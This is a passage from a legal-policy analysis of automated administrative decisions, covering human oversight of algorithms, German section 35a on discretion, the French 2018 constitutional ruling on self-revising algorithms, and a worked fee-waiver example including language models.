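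The experiments described above tested scores, grades and recommendations, but welfare offices have started to use other tools. AUTO-WELF (2025), a policy brief from a European research project, counts chatbots built on language models as part of welfare automation. Officials may treat a drafted ruling differently from a grade. An official who receives only a grade still has to write the reasons, which usually means opening the file. An official who receives a finished draft can agree in seconds, but has to write something new to disagree.

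An authority could reduce that difference by showing officials drafts for both outcomes, since the same language model can write reasons for the opposite outcome just as quickly, or by letting officials choose an outcome before any text appears. This might make departures easier, but it would also produce convincing reasons for a decision that an official had hardly thought about. Experiments with grades cannot settle which effect would be stronger. A useful trial would give officials with a normal workload real files and drafts containing known errors, and count how many errors they correct.

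### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, much as Article 22 does. Others stress that officials may depart from the machine's advice, or require their involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests otherwise.

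Green also argues that such laws can make matters worse. A system too inaccurate or too controversial to run alone becomes acceptable once the authority promises that a person will check it. If the person cannot check it properly, the promise does little except give the public a false sense of security and let the vendor and the agency shift the blame to the official who signed. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green makes a similar point about Google's decisions to ban Gmail accounts, where the people overseeing the algorithm have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

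Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then have to be able to review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed. Lawmakers, however, have mostly continued to treat human oversight itself as the safeguard. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that keeping a person in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for public-sector AI in the United States.

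One reply is that review can work if an authority designs for it, as with the Allegheny screeners. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) gives another example, from an agency where algorithms had mostly made caseworkers' jobs harder. Decisions became inconsistent, and staff spent time repairing processes the software had disrupted. But one simple tool, built around the caseworkers' own decisions, led to better outcomes after the agency invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly. This counts against the view that people can never oversee algorithms. It also supports Green's demand for evidence first, because few authorities buy software intending to spend more on staff.

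*Better together* connects human oversight with fairness through bias correction, accountability and empathy. On this view, an official may be worth having even if they catch no more errors than the software would, because a resident can explain an unusual situation to a person and hold that person responsible. The argument seems sound, but it depends on how officials and citizens interact in practice. Polish counsellors spoke to everyone they profiled, yet the ministry advised them to conceal the questionnaire, and some unemployed people did not know they had a profile.

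Gaudeul and colleagues want oversight to rely less on individuals. The professionals they interviewed asked for guidance on when to override the machine and for feedback on whether their decisions were right. The researchers suggest that organisations check overrides for bias, monitor outcomes, and direct officials towards factors that only a person can judge. Green could accept most of these suggestions.

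The effect of removing the requirement for human oversight remains disputed. If authorities would run the same software anyway, review by even a hurried official is better than none. If the promise of a human check is what gets the software approved, the requirement may cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. The answer probably varies from one system to another. When assessing a particular decision, it is safer to treat effective review as something the authority has to demonstrate.

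### What fits into 7.2 minutes

Suppose the invented city stops granting waivers automatically. Its software now proposes a result for all 40,000 requests, and an official signs each one. After meetings, training and phone calls, each of the three officials has about 1,600 hours a year for files. Together they have 4,800 hours, or 7.2 minutes per request.

An official could review a proposed decision in six and a half minutes: a minute and a half to read the resident's letter, two and a half minutes to compare the software's income figure with the bank statements, one to check the rent against the lease, one to read the proposal and its reasons, and half a minute to approve it. That is enough time to catch a misread salary or a missing rent payment. These times are guesses, which a city could replace by timing its own staff.

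That leaves the official 42 seconds to decide whether the payment would cause undue hardship and, if so, whether the city should use its power to waive the fee. The official can check the software's arithmetic but has no time to call the resident, study a doctor's letter or look up how the city treated a similar case, and so can hardly exercise the city's discretion.

The budget also limits how often officials can disagree with the software. Suppose a request takes 20 minutes when the official departs from the proposal, because somebody has to write new reasons. If officials depart in a share *p* of cases, the average time per request is 6.5 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* minutes. This must not exceed 7.2 minutes, so *p* can be at most 0.7 ÷ 13.5, or about 5.2%, which is roughly 2,070 requests a year. If the software were wrong in 10% of cases, officials who spotted all 4,000 errors could correct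 only about half of them before a backlog built up.

The city could raise this limit in several ways:

- If templates or drafting software cut the time for a departure to 10 minutes, officials could depart in 20% of cases.
- If the city hired more staff, correcting all 4,000 errors would take 7.85 minutes per request on average, or about 3.3 full-time officials. The extra third of a post would pay for the corrections but not for a more careful look at each file.
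- If software granted 25,000 waivers by itself, the officials would have 19.2 minutes for each of the other 15,000 requests, and time would hardly limit departures at all, although the automatic waivers would again need a legal basis of their own.

### Signs an auditor can look for

The override rate is the obvious first check, and a rate near Poland's 0.58% needs an explanation. Green mentions official guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. But Green also warns that overrides prove little by themselves, because people override good advice as well as bad. A manager could also raise the rate by telling everyone to change one proposal in 20. The rate is more useful when broken down by official, outcome and whether the change helped or hurt the resident. If officials turn proposed waivers into refusals but never the reverse,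 they may be protecting the budget.

An auditor can test whether officials notice mistakes by planting some in their work. The auditor could take 60 closed requests, alter the income figure in each so that the proposal is wrong, mix them into the normal workload and hold back the letters. If officials correct 50 of them, the review works for that type of error, but if they correct only five, the city will struggle to argue that its officials decide. The test should also include requests where the arithmetic is right but the circumstances are unusual, to show whether officials consider anything besides the numbers.

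Time per case is easy to get from the software's logs, but the average can be misleading. A mean of seven minutes could come from some difficult files and many approvals that took 20 seconds each, so the auditor should look at the whole distribution. The logs can also overstate review time, because an official may leave a file open during lunch.

Officials cannot correct a proposal if it is all they see, so the auditor should check whether they can open the application, the evidence and the figures the software used, and whether they did so before approving. In the city's case, approving a refusal without opening the attached bank statements would be hard to defend. The auditor should also check who entered the data and whether anyone changed an answer after seeing the result, because the Polish counsellors' experience suggests that some decisions are made at those points.

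Officials also need to be free to depart from the proposal. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention by whether the person has the competence and authority to change the output. A job description is weak evidence of either. The auditor should check whether officials need a supervisor's consent or a written justification to depart from a proposal but not to accept it, and whether departures count against their targets. The city could keep its log of departures, which is needed to calculate an override rate, and still treat both choices alike by asking for a short reason every time. The auditor should also ask several officials, without their manager present, to describe the last proposal they changed and what happened afterwards.

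## Deciding whether the matter involves discretion under German law

If no official really decides a case, Article 22 of the GDPR requires an authorising law, and German law also limits which decisions can be automated. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue a decision "entirely by automatic devices" only if a legal provision permits this "and neither discretion nor a margin of assessment exists".

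### The provision that permits automation

According to Ludwigs and Velling, an act of parliament, a regulation or a municipal bylaw can permit full automation, but an authority cannot give itself permission in an internal guideline. Constitutional law determines which of the three is necessary. The more a decision matters for people's fundamental rights, the stronger the case for an act of parliament. The permitting provision does not have to mention section 35a.

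Parliament had a practical reason for not letting the authorities decide whether to automate. Once software runs a procedure, programmers have to build every change in the law into it, which can take considerable time. A legislature that permits automation therefore accepts that later amendments may be applied late. Stegmüller, one of the critics whom Ludwigs and Velling cite, calls the requirement of legal permission formalistic and hostile to e-government.

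The requirement also covered systems that had existed for decades. Nobody had passed a law permitting traffic lights to issue decisions without an official, or machines to mark multiple-choice exams. Most lawyers exempt these systems by reading section 35a narrowly, since the systems pose none of the dangers it is meant to prevent. Others find the permission for traffic lights in the road traffic regulations, and ask whether the machine's exam mark is a decision or only a step towards one.

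### Why legislators excluded discretion

The Bundestag's finance committee proposed section 35a in May 2016 while working on a tax procedure bill. It briefly justified the exclusion by saying that exercising discretion and assessing the facts of an individual case both require a human act of will. Ludwigs and Velling think the underlying concern is justice in the individual case, which they believe automatic systems cannot provide, at least so far.

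Bull's argument implies that handing the procedure over to the machine is a sufficient act of will for a tax bill. This makes the committee's reason awkward, because it is then unclear why the same act is not enough for a fee waiver. I think knowledge explains the difference better than will does.

In a bound decision, the legislature has already settled which facts count and what follows from them, so a programmer can write those rules into software. A discretionary decision requires someone to weigh the facts of the individual case against the purpose of the law, and the people who approved the software did not know those facts when they approved it.

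The exclusion covers broad planning and regulatory choices as well as the ordinary discretion that a fee bylaw grants with the word "may". Ludwigs and Velling describe it as only a warning to lawmakers because a special statute can override it, but a German authority without such a statute must still follow it. Austria made the opposite choice in 2026.

### The different test in tax and social law

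Instead of section 35a, tax offices apply section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code (*Abgabenordnung*), and social security bodies apply section 31a of Book X of the Social Code. Both provisions took effect on 1 January 2017 and allow full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. They authorise automation directly, so a tax office does not need a further provision before it automates its assessments. Section 31a covers social administration very generally. A typical use is adjusting the amount of a running benefit for a large number of people in the same position.

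Section 35a excludes whole types of decision from full automation, so if the statute uses the word "may", no case under it can be fully automated. Under the tax and social provisions, whether full automation is allowed depends on the individual case. Software can assess an employee who has only a salary and the standard deductions, while an official assesses someone who claims the cost of an unusual medical treatment under the same tax code.

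Read literally, this could let software exercise discretion whenever a case looked easy. The finance committee did not intend that, at least in social law. According to its explanation of section 31a, an official must be involved wherever there is discretion or a margin of assessment, or where automatic devices cannot apply the legal condition to the facts. The section itself does not state this requirement, so a court would have to rely on the committee's explanation or read the requirement into the phrase about a reason for an official to step in.

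Tax law makes one concession in section 155(4), which lets software attach ancillary clauses to an assessment, such as a reservation that the office may review it later, if the finance ministry has ordered this in general terms. Attaching such a reservation is ordinarily discretionary, but the legislature allowed the ministry to decide once for whole groups of taxpayers. Section 35a does not allow other authorities to do this.

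### Discretion with only one lawful outcome

Sometimes the circumstances leave an authority only one lawful way to use its discretion. German lawyers call this a reduction of discretion to zero. Suppose one of the invented city's water mains bursts and ruins a resident's flat, and the city then charges her a fee for clearing the debris. She proves hardship. The bylaw says that the city "may" waive the fee, but it is hard to think of a lawful reason for refusing.

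Commentators disagree about whether section 35a still excludes full automation in such a case. Windoffer thinks it does. Ludwigs and Velling agree with the majority that a decision with only one lawful outcome is in substance a bound decision, whatever word the statute uses. But they accept this only if the reduction comes from guidelines or other reasons that apply to many cases. The burst main is a reason specific to one resident, and they thought it was not yet technically possible for an algorithm to recognise and assess such reasons.

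The technical doubt dates from 2023, and language models can now read a letter about a burst water main without difficulty. The legal doubt, which other commentators had already raised, remains more convincing. To establish that only one outcome is lawful, somebody has to consider everything that might support a different one, which is much the same work as exercising the discretion.

A statute can also give the authority a choice but indicate the normal result, from which it should depart only in exceptional cases. Martini and Nink argue that such decisions are still unsuitable for full automation, because the authority must check each case for unusual features that would require a different result. Ludwigs and Velling find this argument convincing.

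### Guidelines that fix the choice in advance

Most authorities write guidelines for discretionary decisions so that different officials treat similar people alike. The constitutional principle of equality then binds the authority to its own practice. If a city has waived a fee for every single parent with an income below a certain amount, it cannot refuse the next such parent without a good reason.

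One argument for treating discretion as programmable is that the authority already exercised its discretion when it wrote the guideline, so deciding a case only requires comparing the facts with a list. A rule-based system can do this more consistently than several officials applying the same guideline. On this view, excluding such decisions from automation protects a human judgement that officials do not actually exercise in individual cases.

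A guideline binds an authority only in the cases for which it was meant. An authority makes an error of discretion if it applies its guideline to an atypical case as if the guideline were a statute. For example, a city's guideline may waive a fee for anyone with an income below €1,200 a month, but a resident with no income may have €300,000 in savings. The city could add a rule about savings, but that rule may not suit the next unusual applicant, whose savings may be in an account that a court has frozen.

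Ludwigs and Velling would allow automation where guidelines reduce the discretion to zero, but they agree with Martini and Nink that authorities must check for atypical cases. It is unclear how much automation that would allow, since almost any guideline has to yield to an atypical case. The most promising way to reconcile the two positions is to filter requests, so that software decides only those that show no unusual features and officials decide the rest.

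Section 24 of the Procedure Act gives such a filter some support. An authority that uses automatic devices must consider facts stated by the person if they matter to the individual case and the automatic procedure would not have established them. But the rule works only if people know what to state. A resident who does not realise that her frozen account is relevant will not mention it. An official might miss it too, but one who notices something odd can telephone and ask.

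Another objection concerns who decides. The finance committee wanted legislators, not the authorities, to identify which procedures are suitable for full automation. If a head of department could turn a discretionary decision into a bound one by signing a guideline, the authority could remove one of the two statutory conditions on its own. This seems a stronger objection than the worry about rare cases, because a better filter would not resolve it. An authority that wants legal certainty should ask the legislature to change the "may" in the statute rather than rely on a guideline.

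### Vague terms that courts review in full

Section 35a mentions discretion and margins of assessment, but not vague terms such as "undue hardship" or "reliability". If a court can fully review how an authority applied such a term, the decision remains bound and the wording of section 35a does not rule out full automation.

Several commentators would extend the exclusion to the more difficult of these terms. They argue that legislators excluded margins of assessment because vague terms are complicated to apply, not because courts review these assessments less closely. They add that judicial review does not make a term easier to program. Ludwigs and Velling reply that the wording hardly allows this extension and that nothing in the drafting history supports it.

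They add that the dispute matters less in practice than in theory. In a complicated case, the person will usually have stated something the software cannot process. Section 24 then requires the authority to take it into account, which normally means passing the file to an official. Tax and social law reach a similar result more directly, because a term that is hard to interpret is itself a reason for an official to handle the case.

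The broadcasting fee is a real example. Under the interstate treaty that governs it, the broadcaster must exempt people in cases of particular hardship. The word "must" makes this a bound decision, so the second condition of section 35a does not prevent automation. Yet the decision requires nearly the same judgement as the city's decision on undue hardship, which German law excludes from full automation. The test is weakest here because it depends on the type of legal freedom and not on the difficulty of the task.

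A court that reviews the term in full can at least correct a wrong answer, but only for people who sue. A misreading built into software affects everyone the rule applies to until someone notices it.

### The effect of a breach

A decision that software issues in breach of section 35a is unlawful, but it is still an administrative decision, so it binds the recipient until the authority or a court sets it aside. Someone who ignores an automated fee notice because no official was involved may find that the deadline for objecting has passed and the debt is enforceable.

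Such a decision is void from the start only in extreme cases. The commentator Hornung gives the example of an authority that automates an obviously unsuitable procedure and so produces grossly flawed decisions, such as plainly discriminatory ones. Lesser errors rarely make a decision void, partly because the boundary between partial and full automation is hard to draw.

If the decision is bound and only the permission is missing, the breach often has no practical consequence. Ludwigs and Velling classify section 35a as a procedural rule. German law lets authorities repair many procedural errors afterwards, and courts disregard some errors that evidently did not affect the result. In December 2021, the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia had no serious doubt that the later decision on a recipient's objection had repaired any lack of permission for a broadcasting fee notice.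 Ludwigs and Velling also cite rulings from Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria and Frankfurt (Oder), but note that the commentator Stelkens disagrees with this lenient approach.

Errors in discretionary decisions are harder to cure. If nobody exercised the discretion, the decision has an error of substance as well as one of procedure, and Ludwigs and Velling, following Hornung, consider the substantive error incurable. This may be too strict where an objection procedure takes place, because the official who decides on the objection normally reviews whether the original decision was sensible as well as lawful, and could exercise the discretion for the first time. Martini and Nink argue that authorities may not automate the review of whether the decision was sensible. If the case goes straight to court, nobody can correct the error, because the judge may not exercise the authority's discretion.

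The breach does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. A claimant would have to show that the authority violated a duty owed to them, for instance by wrongly keeping an unusual case in the automatic procedure, and that the resulting delay caused a loss. Repairing the breach under German procedural law probably would not excuse a missing authorisation under Article 22 either, because the CJEU treats that article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

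### Which procedures run automatically

The two main uses of the permission are vehicle registration and the broadcasting fee. The Road Traffic Act and the vehicle registration regulation allow standard registrations over the internet without an official's involvement, completing a process that began in 2015. The broadcasting treaty has permitted fully automated fee notices since 1 June 2020 and, like section 35a, excludes discretion. Both are mass procedures that depend on standard facts, namely who owns the car or who lives at the address.

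Ludwigs and Velling regard automated tax assessment as the pioneering project and the most important in practice, but they do not say what share of assessments is issued without an official. The share of returns filed electronically does not show this, because an official may still process an electronic return.

Tax law has the most developed system for selecting cases for officials to review. A taxpayer can remove a return from the automatic procedure by using a designated field to explain why an official should look at it. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code also allows the tax authorities to use risk management software, but they must select enough cases at random for a full check, have officials examine the cases the software flags, let officials pick further cases themselves, and review the system regularly. They must not publish details of the system if doing so could endanger the even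 and lawful collection of tax.

The random sample is worth copying because it can help an authority estimate how often its automatic decisions are wrong. A filter for known risks cannot reveal errors that its designers did not expect. Neither section 35a nor section 24 requires a random sample, so an authority that automates fee notices under the general Act could comply with both and still not know its error rate.

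Machert (2021), in *Automatisierungsgebote im Verwaltungsverfahren*, argues that authorities can be required, not just permitted, to automate suitable decisions with rule-based systems, because their freedom to organise their own procedures can shrink until automation is the only lawful choice. Machert uses child benefit as an example. The Procedure Act does require authorities to act simply, expediently and quickly, but the argument depends on which decisions are suitable, which in turn involves the disputes about guidelines and vague terms.

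### Differences between the states

Most state authorities apply section 35a or a copy of it. Berlin, Brandenburg, Lower Saxony, Rhineland-Palatinate, Saxony and Saxony-Anhalt refer to the federal Act as it stands at any given time, so a federal amendment would normally change the law there automatically. States with their own copy, including North Rhine-Westphalia, Hesse and Baden-Württemberg, would have to amend it themselves, and until then software that is lawful in Saxony could be unlawful in North Rhine-Westphalia.

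Bavaria took a different approach in its Digital Act of 2022, and neither the Act's wording nor the official explanation of the bill excludes discretion. Authorities that run fully automated procedures must regularly check whether their systems are suitable, objective and economical, and must provide suitable controls and legal remedies for any use of artificial intelligence. They may enforce a fully automated decision immediately, before any challenge is resolved, only where a statute authorises immediate enforcement.

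Bremen and Thuringia had no general provision on full automation. Because Article 22 of the GDPR requires an authorising law, Ludwigs and Velling conclude that fully automated decisions are probably unlawful in both states until they pass one, regardless of the old dispute about the human act of will. That dispute could still matter for decisions about companies, which the GDPR does not protect.

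### Plans for reform

In its *Modernisierungsagenda für Staat und Verwaltung (Bund)* (Bundesregierung, 2025), published in October 2025, the federal government promises to develop the Procedure Act to make AI easier to use and to include a legal basis for fully automated administrative decisions. As section 35a already recognises such decisions, the most likely purpose is to permit them generally, as in tax law, so that authorities no longer have to find a separate permission. The agenda, which the government describes as a declaration of intent, leaves open whether discretionary decisions would remain excluded.

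The agenda also proposes to reduce bureaucracy by giving authorities wider discretion. Under the present section 35a, any decision made discretionary could not be fully automated. In some fields, the government would have to choose between wider discretion and full automation, unless it also relaxed the exclusion.

In December 2025, the chancellor and the state premiers agreed on a joint programme, Bund und Länder's *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda* (2025). Several of its planned changes would affect automated decisions indirectly:

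- From the end of 2027, people would have to file an objection before suing only where a statute expressly requires it. Authorities would then have fewer chances to repair an automated decision that lacked a permission.
- Unless a special law provided otherwise, a permit would count as granted three months after the applicant had submitted all the documents. Someone could thus obtain a permit without either an official or software having decided anything.
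- Authorities could handle minor matters, such as applications for up to €600, without every formal step, including the hearing in some cases. This would give them more freedom over the procedure, but would not turn a discretionary decision into a bound one.

Parliament amended the Procedure Act in 2026 but did not change section 35a. The changes in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026) concern electronic communication, early public participation, electronic evidence and deemed approvals. The Bundestag passed the bill on 21 May and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, approved it on 12 June, according to the Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026). The government planned to put a further bill on the Act to the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026. It is to contain the new rules on deemed approvals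 and other measures from the joint programme, and would be an obvious place for the promised legal basis.

Special statutes may also change the rules. In June 2026, the interior ministry drafted a law on AI in the migration administration (Bundesministerium des Innern, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung*, 2026), citing rising numbers of applications, limited staff and inconsistent practice. A draft has no legal effect, but anyone assessing an automated decision should check the special law for that field before section 35a.

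### The fee waivers

A real German city would first have to check its state's law on municipal charges. These laws often apply parts of the Fiscal Code to local taxes and fees, in which case the general Procedure Act may not apply. This example assumes that the Act does apply and contains a provision identical to section 35a.

The city's bylaw does not authorize full automation. The council could probably amend it to do so, since a bylaw can be a sufficient legal provision, but the bylaw would also need the safeguards that Article 22 requires. A memo from the head of the finance department would not be enough.

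Even with the permission, full automation would be unlawful because the word "may" gives the authority discretion. Section 35a makes no exception for favourable decisions, so the 25,000 waivers that the software would grant would also be unlawful.

The finance department might try to solve this with a guideline under which the software waives the fee whenever income is below a certain amount, plus a free-text field for special circumstances. If 12,000 residents filled in the field, the three officials could spend their 4,800 hours on those requests, or 24 minutes per request. The software would decide the other 28,000. This is a sensible way to organise the work, and some commentators would accept it because, in their view, the guideline had reduced the discretion to zero. A court could equally hold that the council had granted a discretion and that nobody had exercised it in 28,000 cases.

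Because the discretion comes from the council's own bylaw, the council could take the safer option of amending it to require the city to waive the fee for anyone with a monthly income below €1,200, and to allow a waiver for others in cases of undue hardship. If the law permitted it and safeguards were in place, software could then grant the waivers under the income rule. It could not refuse anyone, because a resident who earns €1,250 might still qualify under the hardship rule, and only an official may decide that. If 22,000 requests came from residents below the threshold, officials would have 16 minutes for each of the remaining 18,000.

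## Deciding whether the system may learn under French law

The word "may" in the invented city's bylaw would stop the city from automating its fee waivers in Germany, but not in France. A French city would have to set its software's rules before using them, keep control of any changes and be able to explain each result to the resident.

### The senators' challenge of 2018

In 2018 the French government wanted to relax the old prohibition on fully automated decisions. According to the Defender of Rights, the government argued that protecting people does not always require human involvement, and gave the calculation of income tax as an example. Article 21 of its data protection bill allowed an authority to base an individual administrative decision on an algorithm alone, provided that the algorithm used no sensitive data, the person could bring an administrative appeal and the authority disclosed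 its use of the algorithm. The article rewrote article 10 of the 1978 Act, which has since become article 47.

A group of senators referred the law to the constitutional court. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), they argued that an authority deciding by algorithm alone would give up its power to assess individual situations. They were especially worried about self-learning algorithms, because an authority cannot know which rules produced a decision if the software has revised them. They said the authority would also hand its power to make regulations to the software, and nobody could publish those regulations in advance.

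The Conseil rejected the challenge. It held that the law lets an authority assess someone's situation by algorithm only under "rules and criteria defined in advance" by the authority, as controller. The law does not permit decisions without a legal basis or the use of rules other than those in force, so the authority gives up none of its power to make regulations. That answers the point about regulations well enough, but the Conseil said much less about individual judgement. It accepted that an algorithm could carry out the individual assessment by itself, and relied on the guarantees that surround it.

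### The guarantees

The first guarantee is the notice and explanation that the Law for a Digital Republic requires for decisions based on an algorithm. An implementing decree lists what the person concerned can obtain on request:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data it processed and where they came from
- the parameters and any weights, as applied to the person's own case
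- the operations the algorithm performed

These duties, now part of the code on relations between the public and the administration, also protect companies and apply even when an official takes part in the decision. The Conseil also concluded that an authority may not base a decision on an algorithm alone if a legally protected secret, such as one that protects the investigation of offences, prevents the authority from disclosing how the algorithm works.

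The person must also be able to bring an administrative appeal, and the authority may not decide the appeal solely by algorithm. If the case goes to court, the judge can require the authority to disclose the algorithm's characteristics. However, *Contrôle des algorithmes et droit du contentieux administratif français* (Guglielmi, 2023) found that French judges treat an algorithm as a mere instrument behind the decision and see no need to examine its contents.

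The ban on sensitive data covers health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, sexual orientation, and genetic and biometric data. It is stricter than Article 22(4) of the GDPR because it makes no exception for laws that serve a substantial public interest. The Defender of Rights notes that much of the social sector processes data about disabilities, and that the CJEU has been interpreting the category to include data that reveal sensitive information only indirectly. On that interpretation, a rent receipt for a wheelchair-accessible flat might be enough to rule out an automatic decision on a fee waiver.

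The last guarantee requires the controller to master the algorithm "and its evolutions" well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how it handled their case. The government's bill already required mastery. On behalf of the Assemblée nationale's law committee, Forteza (2018) added the duty to explain through *Amendement n° CL237*, and said that it would prevent authorities from making decisions with algorithms they could no longer control or explain, "such as deep learning algorithms".

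### What the Conseil held about self-revision

The Conseil derived its best-known rule from this duty to explain. An authority may not base an individual decision solely on algorithms "capable of revising by themselves the rules they apply" without the controller's "control and validation".

The rule applies only where the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision, and it allows an algorithm to propose new rules for itself as long as the authority checks and approves them before they take effect. It is therefore narrower than a ban on self-learning algorithms in public administration, which is how it is usually summarised. But because of the word "capable", an authority cannot defend a system that could change its own rules without approval by showing that the rules have not changed yet.

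Forteza's remark about deep learning is a sponsor's explanation, which is not law, and the Conseil did not repeat it. The duty that Forteza added is law, however, and it applies to every fully automated decision about an individual, whether or not the software can revise itself. An authority could therefore comply with the rule on self-revision and still break the law because it cannot explain the result.

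### Whether the decision forbids automated discretion

The decision prohibits automated decisions based on rules that the authority has not fixed in advance, but it does not prohibit automating discretionary decisions. The senators had argued that authorities would stop exercising their power of assessment, and they lost. If a French city writes down when it will waive a fee, the decision does not prevent software from applying those criteria merely because the bylaw says the city "may" waive it.

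Parliament had considered a stricter text. Joissains (2018), the Senate's rapporteur for the bill, proposed in *Amendement n° COM-60* to allow full automation only for strictly applying legal provisions to facts already established and classified by other means. She wanted to reserve algorithms for cases that call for no power of assessment. She feared that software would overlook circumstances it had not been programmed to consider, and that authorities would use black boxes and hide their own choices behind a machine. Her example of the last danger was the former university admissions system, which had ranked applicants by criteria that no regulation set out.

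The Senate's law committee adopted the amendment, but the limit is absent from the provision that reached the Conseil. The limit would have been stricter than Germany's section 35a, which lets software apply a vague term if the decision is bound. Under Joissains's text, an official would first have had to find that a payment would cause a particular resident undue hardship, and making that finding is most of the work of deciding the case. Parliament had this wording before it and passed the law without it, so the same limit would be hard to read into the law.

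Automated decisions could still conflict with a separate duty of French authorities to examine the particular circumstances of each case before taking an individual decision. Guglielmi traces this duty to a Conseil d'État ruling of 1920. Guidelines may structure an authority's discretion, but they cannot justify mechanical or stereotyped decisions. Guglielmi nevertheless believes that algorithms can comply, because the rule requires a case-by-case examination but does not require a human to carry it out, and an algorithm processes data specific to each person. Guglielmi answers the old objection that a machine has no will much as Bull did in Germany.

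This argument is persuasive for software that receives all the relevant information. But Guglielmi describes the required examination as exhaustive, and a form with fields only for income, rent and household size does not allow one. If a resident's flat has burned down and the form has no field for that, the city decides without considering the fire. A French court could annul a refusal on that ground without contradicting the 2018 decision.

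### Three versions of the city's software

Suppose the city first uses a decision table with five bands for income per person and four for the share of income spent on rent. Each of the 20 cells contains either "waive" or "refuse". The city exercises its discretion when it fills in the cells, so the criteria are defined in advance and change only when somebody edits the table. The city can also tell the resident by letter which cell applied. The table easily passes the 2018 tests, although the city still needs some way to identify cases like the burned-down flat.

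If the city uses a frozen model trained on its past waiver decisions, the ban on self-revision does not apply. Whether the city has "defined" the rules is debatable, because it chose the data and the objective but wrote no rule. The better view is probably that an authority defines a rule by examining and adopting it, even if a machine drafted it. If the requirement of predefined rules excluded everything a machine had learned, the Conseil would hardly have needed a separate sentence about algorithms that revise themselves.

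Whether an authority can meet the duty to explain depends on the kind of model. Some trained models simply add up points. One might start everyone at 20 points, add 30 if rent takes more than 40% of income and 25 for each dependent child, and waive the fee at 60. A childless resident who spends 45% of her income on rent gets 50 points, and the city can tell her exactly why she fell 10 short. It could not do the same with a neural network that has two million weights. The Defender of Rights quotes the lawyer Winston Maxwell, who thinks that the exact weighting in such models "will remain a mystery" and that the available methods can only approximate it. The Defender therefore questions whether authorities may use learning algorithms even for partly automated decisions, where the decree also entitles people to the weights. That doubt seems reasonable for the network but not for the points model,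 whose weights anyone can read.

In the third version, the model retrains every month on its own latest decisions. Suppose officials used to grant 40% of requests from self-employed residents, depending on details in their letters that the model does not receive. The model gives each of these residents a 40% chance of a waiver and, because it grants only above 50%, refuses them all. After retraining on those refusals, it predicts that the city never grants waivers to the self-employed. If the city later lowered the threshold to 30%, the original model would grant all these requests, but the retrained one would still refuse them. Nobody at the city chose that rule, and French law forbids the city from relying on this system alone to decide requests.

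The city could keep retraining if it approved each new version first. For instance, it could run the new version on 1,000 closed requests, have an official study every case whose outcome changed, and install the version only if the changes were justified. The system would then be a series of frozen models. The Conseil did not say how thorough the validation must be. Clicking "install" every month without looking at the results would presumably not be enough, for the same reason that clicking "approve" on a refusal is not a real decision.

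### Large language models

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it processes a resident's letter, so it does not learn from one request how to treat the next. In that respect it resembles the second version of the city's software, and the rule on self-revision would not prevent the city from using it.

Even if a model's weights stay fixed, the system around it can change the rules it applies. Some systems let a model keep notes between cases, use its own past decisions as precedents or rewrite its own instructions. If the authority has not approved the resulting changes to the rules, this looks like what the Conseil prohibited. A supplier may also replace the model behind an online service overnight. The algorithm has not revised itself, but the city has still failed to control how it changes. A city that wants to rely on such a service should insist on a fixed version and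 on notice of any change.

Even a fixed version of a language model is hard to reconcile with the duty to explain. Article 47 requires an account of how the processing handled the person's case, but the reasons a model writes for a refusal may not reflect the computation that produced it, however plausible they are. An instruction such as "waive the fee where payment would be unduly hard" is also barely a predefined criterion, since it leaves the model to decide what hardship means. The duty to explain is therefore the main obstacle to letting language models decide alone, followed closely by the requirement of predefined criteria.

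Article 47 allows a decision to be made without an official only if the processing can be explained. This condition applies even though the reasons officials give can be rationalisations too, and French law accepts those.

A more promising design would use the language model only to extract the income, the rent and any unusual event from the letter and attachments. A decision table would then determine the result. The city would have defined the criteria, and the resident could see the extracted facts and the rule. If the model read €1,850 as €1,350, she could not see why, but she could notice the mistake and prove it. Requests with medical letters would still have to go to an official because of the ban on sensitive data.

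### University admissions

From 2011, a French platform called Admission post-bac (APB) assigned applicants to oversubscribed, non-selective university courses without any human involvement. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), it ranked them by school district, order of preference and family situation, and then drew lots. In August 2017 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, gave the ministry formal notice to end several breaches of the 1978 Act, including the full automation of these decisions. Applicants who had complained had received a standard reply that did not mention how the algorithm worked.

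Parcoursup replaced APB in 2018. Each university ranks its own applicants, and a national algorithm then sends out the offers in order, following fixed, published rules. The algorithm's designers still had to interpret the law, as the computer scientist Claire Mathieu recalls in Réveillère (2023), in *Journée sur les algorithmes d'aide à la décision publique*. The statute required a minimum percentage of scholarship holders, which could mean 5% of the offers or 5% of the students who finally enrolled. The designers and lawyers decided to apply the percentage to offers. When the scholarship quota conflicted with a cap on applicants from other districts, the designers referred the question back to the legislature, which gave priority to the scholarship holders. Writing rules in advance can expose choices that officials would otherwise have made case by case without anyone noticing.

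The universities' own rankings are more controversial. Their admissions committees may use a spreadsheet supplied by the ministry or their own software. Parliament exempted these tools from the ordinary disclosure duties to protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations. Applicants can ask only for the criteria and the academic reasons in their own case. The students' union UNEF challenged this exemption.

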